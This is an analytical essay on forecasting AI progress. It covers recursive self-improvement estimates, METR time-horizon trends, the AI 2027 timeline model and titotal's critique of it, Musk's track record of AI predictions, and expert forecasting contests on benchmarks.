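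Each part has its own version of the ratio r, and Tadepalli estimates both from past trends:

- For efficiency, AI gets about 2.5 times more work out of a given amount of compute each year, while research staff has grown about 2.4 times a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.
- For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and the spread of human working times across METR's tasks. On his estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. He credits better methods with just under half of the horizon's growth and more compute with the rest. The resulting ratio is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

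The capability estimate assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. GPT-5's uneven record on tasks of similar length contradicts this, and METR's tasks are tidier than real research. But efficiency has the lower ratio in 80 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, so capability could be considerably weaker than estimated and still not be the main constraint.

Both ratios exceed 1 in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, and he stresses that this share is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress is by far the largest source of uncertainty. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which could make the 49 percent figure too high, and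 AI with better research judgement than any human, which could make it too low.

The two papers seem to disagree because they answer different questions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback loop has been with recent models, when people still did much of the research. Tadepalli asks where the trends lead if they continue until AI does most of the research. Both estimate that efficiency grows about as fast as research inputs, which puts the loop close to the boundary between fading and accelerating. Their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the two papers use some of the same data.

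### Has the loop begun?

People who argue about whether recursive self-improvement has begun often mean different things by it. According to METR's note, some, including Musk, use the term for any feedback from AI to its own improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause superexponential growth, and Anthropic reserves it for AI that can build its successor without people. It is clearly happening by Musk's definition but clearly not by Anthropic's. The second definition is the one that matters for forecasting, and the evidence on whether AI meets it is unsettled.

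Leaders of the companies with the most direct data are worried. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for regulation and a broader slowdown in AI development (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that accelerating progress was creating new dangers and said he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

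Clark and Marina Favaro give the fullest argument for this view in *When AI builds itself*. The usual objection is that people still choose which problems to work on, and that this judgement matters most. They reply that breakthroughs such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already good at. They expect progress to compound even if AI never learns good judgement, because each researcher can direct far more work.

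Anthropic's tests suggest that its models' research judgement is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher had erred. On 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

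In one experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

The argument that most progress comes from routine work is reasonable, but it implies compounding only if routine work doesn't run into other limits. It would better support a lasting increase in the pace of research than a pace that keeps increasing.

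### Why past trends would become a poor guide

Data on algorithmic progress come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research, so the trends reflect how quickly laboratories hired staff and bought chips. If AI does a growing share of the research, the process behind those trends is disappearing, and a longer record of it would not make forecasts more reliable.

The uncertainty about r makes it unclear whether growth will speed up, slow down or hold steady. In Tadepalli's simulations, the smaller of the two ratios has a median of 0.99 and a 95 percent interval of 0.44 to 2.21. In the long run, doubling the total research ever done would leave the growth rate almost unchanged at the median, cut it by about a third at the bottom of the interval, and more than double it at the top. A forecaster who extends the current trend is in effect assuming that r is close to 1.

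The shape of this growth would also be hard to recognise early. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that a self-improvement loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be fast without self-amplification. Rising investment in chips, for instance, could produce a burst of progress that looks like self-improvement. If growth did start to accelerate, limits on compute, data or electricity would eventually slow it, producing an S-curve. Genewein and colleagues note that nobody knows at what point such limits would take hold. They warn that when growth may be this fast, uncertainty increases so quickly that a median forecast may be of little use for making decisions.

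This supports Musk's claim that AI is hard to predict more than his claim that forecasts are always too cautious, because r could be above or below 1. Direct measurements of the loop would be the most useful data. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how fast their methods are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The share of code that Claude writes is much easier to count, but it isn't in their equation.

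## Turning a trend into a date: the AI 2027 forecast

Even a forecaster who is sure that a trend will hold can't get a date from it without choosing a target. If growth is steady, the calculation is

wait = log₂(target ÷ present level) × doubling time

where the logarithm counts the doublings still to come. METR's highest standard estimate of a 50% time horizon is at least 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. From 16 hours, a work-month (167 hours) is 3.4 doublings away, a work-year (2,000 hours) is 7.0 and ten work-years are 10.3. The table gives the waits from April 2026 for the three doubling times that METR got by starting its trend line in 2024, 2023 and 2019.

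| Target | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 10 months (February 2027) | 15 months (June 2027) | 22 months (February 2028) |
| Work-year | 20 months (December 2027) | 30 months (October 2028) | 45 months (January 2030) |
| Ten work-years | 30 months (October 2028) | 44 months (December 2029) | 66 months (October 2031) |

Raising the target from a month to a year doubles every wait. Using the slowest doubling time instead of the fastest multiplies the wait by 2.2, so the target matters about as much as the rate. The starting level matters less. If the true horizon in April was 8 or 32 hours instead of 16, each date moves by one doubling time, or three to six and a half months.

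METR can measure how quickly AI is becoming able to complete longer programming tasks. But forecasters have to judge how long a task AI must manage, and how reliably, before it can replace a company's programmers, because no test shows this.

### When each doubling takes less time

Now suppose that growth is superexponential. The first doubling takes a time T, and each one after it takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take

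T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n rises, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into a time of 10T. If the first doubling takes 89 days, the horizon becomes infinite after 890 days, or about two years and five months.

The change hardly affects near targets. A work-month arrives after 267 days, instead of 301 under steady growth. But ten work-years arrive after 589 days instead of 916, and a target a thousand times longer than that takes another 196 days instead of another 887.

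People who choose very different targets will therefore get similar dates from this curve. Their agreement comes from the shape of the curve and isn't evidence for any of the targets. The date depends instead on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling takes 5 percent less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,780 days. At 20 percent, that happens after 445 days. A few years of noisy measurements can't reliably distinguish these rates.

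### The AI 2027 model, step by step

The best-known forecast to use such a curve is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027, and has two endings, one of them fatal to humanity. The dates rest partly on a model that *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes in detail.

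AI 2027 forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive. A company with such a system could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer. The simpler of the two forecasting methods extends METR's trend in 80% horizons. The table gives the forecasters' median inputs, with 80 percent ranges in brackets.

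| Input | Eli Lifland | Nikola Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon required | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doublings get shorter / stay the same / get longer | 45% / 45% / 10% | 40% / 50% / 10% |
| Extra time to make the coder fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
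| Speed-up of algorithmic progress once it exists | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times (2 to 20) |

Lifland thought a six-month horizon on real work would be enough. He raised the requirement to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects and the people METR timed were not the best in their field. Jurkovic chose a much lower figure, partly because those people themselves had a horizon of only about 90 minutes. The 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise between METR's long-run trend and the faster trend since 2024.

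The program randomly draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range of dates. The median inputs alone show how the calculation works. Ten work-years is 80,000 times 15 minutes, or 16.3 doublings. These take 73 months if each doubling takes 4.5 months, but 37 months if each takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Jurkovic's requirement is 9.9 doublings away, which takes 45 months at the steady pace or 29 months if the doubling time shrinks. The two forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of 83, but with shrinking doubling times this changes the date by only eight months.

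The model then allows for AI speeding up the research. Algorithmic progress supplies half of all progress at the start and growth in computing power supplies the other half, which AI doesn't speed up. If V is the speed-up of algorithmic progress, the overall pace is

(1 + V) / 2

V starts at about 1.1 and rises exponentially with the share of the distance covered, reaching 8.5 at the milestone in Lifland's case. Halfway there, V is 3.1 and overall progress runs at twice its original pace. The whole journey takes about 52 percent as long as it would otherwise. For Lifland, this takes roughly 20 months off the shrinking curve and 37 months off the steady one. (The model also subtracts about a month because companies have better models internally than they release.)

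With Lifland's median inputs, the milestone arrives in January 2027 on the shrinking curve and in September 2028 on the steady one. So the allowance for faster research affects the date about as much as the choice of curve does. There was much less evidence for that allowance than for METR's trend, because Lifland and Jurkovic had to estimate how useful a future system would be to its developers.

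### Same method, later date

Lifland puts more weight on a second method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. This method forecasts when AI will match the best human on those tasks, then adds time for each ability the AI would still need to become a superhuman coder. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates for the same steps. The table gives the median estimates in months, assuming the 2024 pace of progress.

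| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Working in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from vague goals without automatic tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Running several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning a company's specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
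| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The resulting median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* endorses the method, so the disagreement comes from the estimates. FutureSearch expected AI to master month-long tasks sooner than the other two did. Its date was later because it expected everything else to take longer, and most of those gaps had no long series of measurements to extrapolate.

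Adjusted for factors outside the models, Lifland's median was 2030 (with an 80 percent range from 2026 to beyond 2050) and Jurkovic's was 2028. The scenario is set in 2027 because that was one of the most likely single years, but none of these medians is a confident prediction of 2027.

### titotal's critique

Two months after publication, a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym examined the model's code. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) mainly criticizes the curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting level. An AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029, even if that required a horizon of a trillion years.

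A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035 because about half of the simulations use curves on which the starting level matters. The test is deliberately absurd, and a curve can be a reasonable approximation over a short stretch even if it fails elsewhere. But it shows that the peak of the forecast depended little on what AI could do in 2025.

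Other objections concern how well the model fits the past:

- Running the research speed-up backwards from 2025 implies that progress had become about 66 percent faster since 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent.
- The "steady" curve also accelerates once the program applies the research speed-up, so nearly all of the forecast assumes superexponential growth.
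- The authors fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the code never uses it. Each forecaster entered a range of dates by judgement instead.
- A graph that the authors had shared as an illustration of the forecast did not come from the model. Its caption said that each doubling got 15 percent easier, while the model used 10.

Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors. He agreed that the graph was misleading, promised to make the write-up clearer and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He also dropped one of the arguments for superexponential growth, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. Titotal had pointed out that shrinking delays make progress between releases look faster than it is.

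Lifland did not accept that the model should leave out everything that lacks good data. He argued that if AI will speed up research, a forecast that ignores this is also wrong, even if it fits the past better. He also defended the assumption that doubling times shrink, because long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Going from a horizon of 100 years to 1,000 should require less new skill than going from one day to ten. He thought superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were still a serious possibility, and put the chance above 10 percent even if doubling times did not shrink on their own.

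The dispute is partly about what a model is for, and *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. A commenter on the critique said the technical details seemed to be free parameters tuned to the forecasters' intuitions, and Lifland conceded that he had probably done this unintentionally to some extent. Lifland's argument about long tasks is plausible, but it supports some shortening of the doubling time at very long horizons, not a 10 percent reduction with each doubling starting at 15 minutes. The forecast is better evidence of what a few well-informed people expected than of where METR's data were heading.

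### Why rival curves fit the same data

We can't tell from METR's data which curve is right, because the curves look almost the same at first. Each curve in the table starts from a 15-minute horizon in March 2025 with a doubling time of about 4.5 months, and the table leaves out any research speed-up. The S-shaped curve levels off at ten hours.

| Date | S-shaped | Steady exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
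|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| March 2027 | 5 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| March 2028 | 9 hours | 64 hours | 5 work-years |

After a year, the highest curve is only about a third above the lowest, while METR's intervals often extend to about double or half the central estimate. After two years, the highest is more than seven times the lowest. By then a forecaster could tell the curves apart, but much of the useful warning time would have passed.

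An S-shaped curve is especially hard to recognise early. When the matching exponential has reached a tenth of the S-curve's ceiling, the S-curve is only about 10 percent below it. The S-curve isn't a full doubling behind until the exponential reaches the ceiling.

To show that real measurements leave the same ambiguity, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's series as it stood in 2025. In the first, each doubling takes 8.4 percent less time than the last. In the second, the growth rate rises more gently, by a fixed amount each year. The two curves fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first reaches an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

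The critique also sets out six possible interpretations of the same data, without endorsing any of them. The dates show when each curve reaches the horizons the two forecasters require.

| Story | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 model with Jurkovic's medians | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
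| The growth rate rises gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | never | never |

Measurements since then make the first two stories very unlikely. Both had the 80% horizon exceeding 240 hours by mid-2026, but METR's usual method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours that June. The other four are harder to rule out. Even the S-curve is still possible, because its ten-hour ceiling applies to 80% horizons. The ceiling is also arbitrary, so its supporters could raise it.

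Some of these curves are more plausible than others, though, and fit is not the only reason to prefer one. Recent growth supports the fast steady pace over METR's long-run trend. A forecaster who chooses an S-curve has to explain what will stop progress, and one who chooses superexponential growth has to give a mechanism, such as AI doing AI research. But choosing a curve for these reasons means relying on a theory, and the resulting date is only as reliable as that theory.

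### The forecast's record

METR's later measurements allow a partial check of the original model. The model's forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out a little over 11 months later. With Lifland's median inputs and the research speed-up, the horizon should have doubled 3.7 times over that period if doubling times shrank, or 2.9 times if they stayed steady. The 50% horizon METR measured doubled 3.6 times, from 60 minutes to 12 hours.

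That nearly matches the shrinking curve, but the model forecasts 80% horizons, which by late 2025 had grown more slowly than its median inputs implied. The result also depends on METR's standard estimate for Opus 4.6. The more sceptical figure of about 5 hours 20 minutes gives only 2.4 doublings. Neither result tests the later part of the curve, where nearly all the disagreement lies.

The authors' dates changed more because of corrections than because of events. Lifland revised the model in May 2025, before the critique appeared. The original version assumed that doubling the speed of research would double the speed of software progress indefinitely, without ideas getting harder to find. Allowing for diminishing returns made the simpler method's median date 13 months later. Together with several smaller changes, this moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029.

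A larger revision followed in December. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the superhuman coder with an automated coder, which can do all of an AI company's coding work but doesn't have to be 30 times faster. The new model uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute such a system requires, then forecasts when a company will have that much. To compare it with the original, the authors also calculated a date for the old milestone. With Lifland's median inputs, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. They attribute the five-year delay to these causes:

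| Cause | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |
| Other changed inputs, including slower growth in 80% horizons | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from the slower growth in 80% horizons. Most of the rest came from rethinking how research works, and part of the largest contribution came from fixing a programming error. A forecaster can track a trend perfectly and still be years off because of a mistake elsewhere in the model.

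The choice of curve still mattered just as much. Kokotajlo preferred superexponential growth, which predicted an automated coder in about 2029. With his other inputs unchanged, steady exponential growth gave 2034, or 2030 if the doubling time was four months, roughly the recent pace. He leaned towards treating the recent speed-up as temporary, because companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning since 2024 and could not keep up that pace once it took up most of their training compute.

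Several newspapers reported the new model as a long delay to the authors' predictions. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the newspapers had compared the most likely year from an old forecast with the medians from new ones. The two measures can differ by years even within one forecast, because AI can't arrive before today but could arrive decades from now, and this long tail makes the median later than the most likely year. In Lifland's May 2025 version of the simpler method, for example, the most likely year was 2027 but the median was February 2029.

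The medians moved later in 2025, then earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo's was 2028 in mid-2025, after the original model had persuaded him to move it back. At the end of the year, his median for an automated coder was late 2029. He said then that he expected growth to slow within a year or two, but that he would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends continued at the same pace. They did, and in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) his median for the automated coder moved to mid-2028. Lifland's, which had been mid-2032, moved earlier by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines again in August, with somewhat more confidence.

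Kokotajlo's date moved by about a year and a half in one direction and then most of the way back, within roughly a year. This comparison is rough because the milestones differ. The changes are small compared with the uncertainty he and Lifland acknowledge. Lifland's 80 percent range in December ran from mid-2027 to 2085, and Kokotajlo gave a 6 percent chance that AGI would not exist even in 2050.

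### If computing power grows more slowly

A slowdown in computing power would delay distant milestones more than near ones. Lifland and Jurkovic expected companies to struggle to keep raising their spending, so they halved the growth rate of computing power from 2029. Computing power supplied half of all progress in their model, so this alone would cut the overall pace by a quarter. Longer project times could slow growth in computing power from 5 times a year to 2.6, which would have almost the same effect if methods kept improving 3 times a year. If better methods also depend on growing budgets, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, the overall pace could fall by half.

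The table applies such a slowdown from January 2029 to the three dates for a ten-work-year horizon calculated from METR's trend.

| Date without a slowdown | Delay at three-quarters of the pace | Delay at half the pace |
|---|---|---|
| October 2028 | none | none |
| December 2029 | 4 months | about a year |
| October 2031 | 11 months | almost 3 years |

The fastest forecast doesn't change, because AI passes the milestone before the slowdown begins. The slowest forecast moves to 2032 or 2034. A slowdown therefore widens the range of dates, and people with short timelines can reasonably pay less attention to it. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030.

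### Dates that depend on decisions

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast assumes that neither governments nor AI companies deliberately slow AI down. This was easy to overlook in 2025, before leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI began to speak in favour of a slowdown.

If every company stopped all AI development for six months, each milestone would arrive about six months later. If only the leading company stopped, the delay would be no longer than its lead over the next one, because the forecast is about whichever company reaches each milestone first. A pause in large training runs alone would delay milestones by less than its full length, since researchers could keep improving their methods and use them when training resumed.

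A trend fitted to past data doesn't show whether companies will agree to such a pause. If they did, and a milestone then arrived late, the delay would show that one of the forecast's conditions had failed, not that the forecast had been wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend stating such conditions explicitly and making separate forecasts for different investment and policy choices, because a government can't learn from a single probability what its own actions would change. They also warn that forecasts can influence the events they predict. A widely read scenario of disaster in 2027 could lead people to slow AI down, or lead a company to think it has to hurry.

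## What forecasters expected and what happened

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Musk once proposed using such shifts to measure whether AI is accelerating. At Stanford in October 2015, he told the investor Steve Jurvetson that AI appeared to be accelerating, and recalled arguing about this with someone who had asked what the vertical axis of a graph showing this would be. Musk suggested plotting the predictions and counting AI as accelerating if the predicted dates come closer from year to year, but not if they recede.

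The idea is useful because it doesn't require anyone to define intelligence or choose a benchmark. It also offers a way to test his 2017 claim that forecasts are always too conservative. If he is right, forecasters should keep having to move their dates earlier.

His example was self-driving cars. In the transcript of Stanford eCorner's *Elon Musk’s Vision for the Future [Entire Talk]* (2015), he gave three successive estimates of how far away they were. The estimates covered the time until the technology worked as a general solution, not the time regulators would take to approve it.

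| Year of estimate | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 10 years | 2022 |
| 2013 | 5 years | 2018 |
| 2015 | 3 years or a little less | 2018 |

Musk's predicted wait for self-driving fell from ten years to five to three. This doesn't by itself show acceleration, because a wait gets a year shorter every year even if the forecaster learns nothing. His predicted date moved four years earlier between 2012 and 2013, then stayed the same. By his own test, self-driving sped up once and then progressed about as he expected.

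Musk's revised date of 2018 was too early. No car on sale that year could drive itself everywhere without a person ready to take over. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Tesla launched its own robotaxis in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. Both services began in limited areas, so neither was the general solution Musk had described. His original date of 2022 was also too early, but by less, so the revision made his forecast worse even though it should have been a sign of acceleration.

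### What moving dates measure

Forecast dates can move earlier even if the growth rate stays constant. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, doubles every year, and passes 1,000 in year 10, but a forecaster always assumes that the latest yearly gain will repeat. In year 2, the forecast date is year 500. In year 5 it is about year 66, and in year 8 about year 14. A forecaster who correctly expected acceleration would have no reason to change the date.

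The test therefore measures how surprised forecasters are. It only detects acceleration if they were assuming a steady rate.

Predicted dates can also move later without progress slowing down. When Jurvetson remarked that a given technology is always 20 years in the future, Musk replied that progress would then be more like a logarithm, meaning that it slows down. Suppose instead that a breakthrough has a constant 10 percent chance of happening each year. The wait until it is more likely than not to have happened is 6.6 years. If this year passes without it, the wait is still 6.6 years, so the predicted date moves a year later.

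Revisions to a forecaster's dates are better evidence of bias. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If the revisions keep going in the same direction, the forecasts are probably biased in the opposite direction.

### Musk's own dates

Musk has also put dates on AI more generally. The table shows five occasions.

| Date of claim | Claim | Falls due | Result |
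|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" is within five years, ten at most | 2019 to 2024 | Too vague to score |
| 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | 2025 | Too early |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human "next year, within two years" | End of 2025, or April 2026 | Too early |
| January 2026 | AGI this year | End of 2026 | Not yet due |
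| January 2026 | AI exceeds the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 | 2030 | Not yet due |
| July 2026 | AI "may" exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years | About 2031 | Not yet due |

Musk made the first claim in a comment on the website Edge. The comment disappeared soon afterwards, but a forum thread, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, preserves the text. The claim is about a risk, which can exist without anything going wrong, so even ten years without harm would not refute it. Readers also disagreed about what would confirm it. One thought much smaller harms would be enough, such as bots eliminating a tenth of jobs, while a later commenter called the prediction wrong, "happily". The same commenter quoted Musk as saying he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, a prediction that is still open.

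Musk's 2020 claim is easier to judge. The Independent's *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'* quotes him as adding that this didn't mean everything would go to hell, only that things would get "unstable or weird". By mid-2025 AI was superhuman at some things, but it was not "vastly smarter than humans" in any general sense. The best model METR had tested still failed about half of the software tasks that take people two hours.

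In the 2024 Reuters report *Musk predicts AI will overtake smartest humans in 2025*, published by BusinessLIVE, Musk defines AGI as AI "smarter than the smartest human". There is no agreed test for this, and someone defending the forecast could point to mathematics, where some models now beat almost everyone. But in August 2026, four months after the later deadline, Claude still did not work fully autonomously in any of the research areas Anthropic measured, and an AI smarter than every human should have done so in at least one.

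Fortune reported the January 2026 claims, along with a prediction that by 2030 more Tesla robots would be great surgeons than there are human surgeons on Earth. In July, according to The Indian Express, Musk told *The Economist* that AI may pass all humans combined in around five years. Taken literally, this date was about a year later than the one he gave six months earlier, and his wording had weakened from "confident" to "may". He was speaking in round numbers, so the change deserves little weight, but it isn't the acceleration his test is meant to detect.

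His dates for AI overtaking individual humans follow the same pattern as his later ones for self-driving. The wait fell from five years in 2020 to two in 2024 and less than one in January 2026, while the date stayed at 2025 or 2026. (The wording of the milestone changed too, so this comparison is loose.)

Every one of Musk's AI dates that can be checked so far was too early, so "always too conservative" doesn't describe his own record. He isn't unusual in this. According to a reply in the 2014 thread, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, once guessed that the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds ours, would come between 2008 and 2015, and widened the range to 2005 to 2020 to be conservative.

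Fortune contrasts Musk's predictions with Bill Gates's view that AI is moving so fast that no expert can know whether it will replace workers in one year or ten. Gates's view is closer to Musk's 2017 claim that AI is very hard to predict than to Musk's confident dates.

### Benchmarks that ran ahead of the forecasts

Forecasts of benchmark scores have a very different record. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a prize pool of $5,000 per question. They had to assign probabilities to the full range of outcomes, and the scoring rewarded them for stating their uncertainty honestly.

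The most striking miss was on MATH, a set of math contest problems. The best score was 6.9 percent when the forecasting contest began, and the forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that the actual score was 50.3 percent. The forecasters had not expected 50 percent until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly high.

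The forecasters' error comes partly from the S-shape of benchmark scores, which can rise very quickly from a low start. In percentage points, scores rose more than seven times as much as the forecasters expected. When the scores are converted with the logistic formula that METR and Epoch AI use, ability still rose almost four times as much as expected.

The record-setting model, Google's Minerva, came out on the forecasts' target date. If it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked fairly accurate. The contest is therefore poor evidence of exactly how wrong they were, though the result was a real surprise. Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026. The group had given only a 25 percent chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one reached in 2022.

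Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made some of them look overconfident. Eli Lifland, who later worked on AI 2027, had published his forecasts for the contest. He thought the limit might explain his miss on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, where the best score reached 68 percent instead of the expected 57. But he was 90 percent sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. One reader suggested that forecasters should have looked at how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks, such as LAMBADA, a language test where they went from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year.

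The forecasts for the other two benchmarks missed by less. Scores for recognising actions in videos rose somewhat faster than expected. Scores for recognising images altered to fool the model rose somewhat more slowly, so even in this contest forecasters did not underestimate progress on every benchmark.

Some forecasters quickly improved. The best MATH score had reached 69.6 percent by June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that this was at the 41st percentile of his own forecast from a year earlier, which means he had slightly overestimated progress. He had slightly underestimated it on MMLU, where the result was at his 66th percentile. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, even though Steinhardt had warned them that simply combining two existing methods should beat their median forecast.

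A larger tournament gave similar results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average chance that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

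| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected machines to capture 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be.

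Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend, and the group's median did not clearly beat it either. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which are easier to extrapolate, so the program's success is weak evidence about AI in particular.

### The same mistake in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

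The set had only 15 problems, so the result is weak evidence of five years of progress in a few weeks. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the previous leaders had each solved one. A reader of the post noted that each of those leaders had solved a different problem, three in all. A model that solves 20 percent of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. The forecast was too low, but 15 problems are too few to tell by how much.

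When a new survey of the panel opened on 20 April 2026, METR's longest time horizon at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

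Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every 216 days, which is close to METR's long-run trend and much slower than the trend since 2024. The experts had apparently extended a trend, but an old one. (Mythos was also a recent release, so the panel was partly guessing a measurement that METR had not yet published.)

The experts' longer-range forecast implied an even slower pace. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight requires 1.2 doublings, so each doubling would take more than two years. Starting from the Mythos result, even METR's long-run trend would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts may have allowed for some chance that progress stalls, which would push the median later, but that chance would have to be large to explain the whole gap.

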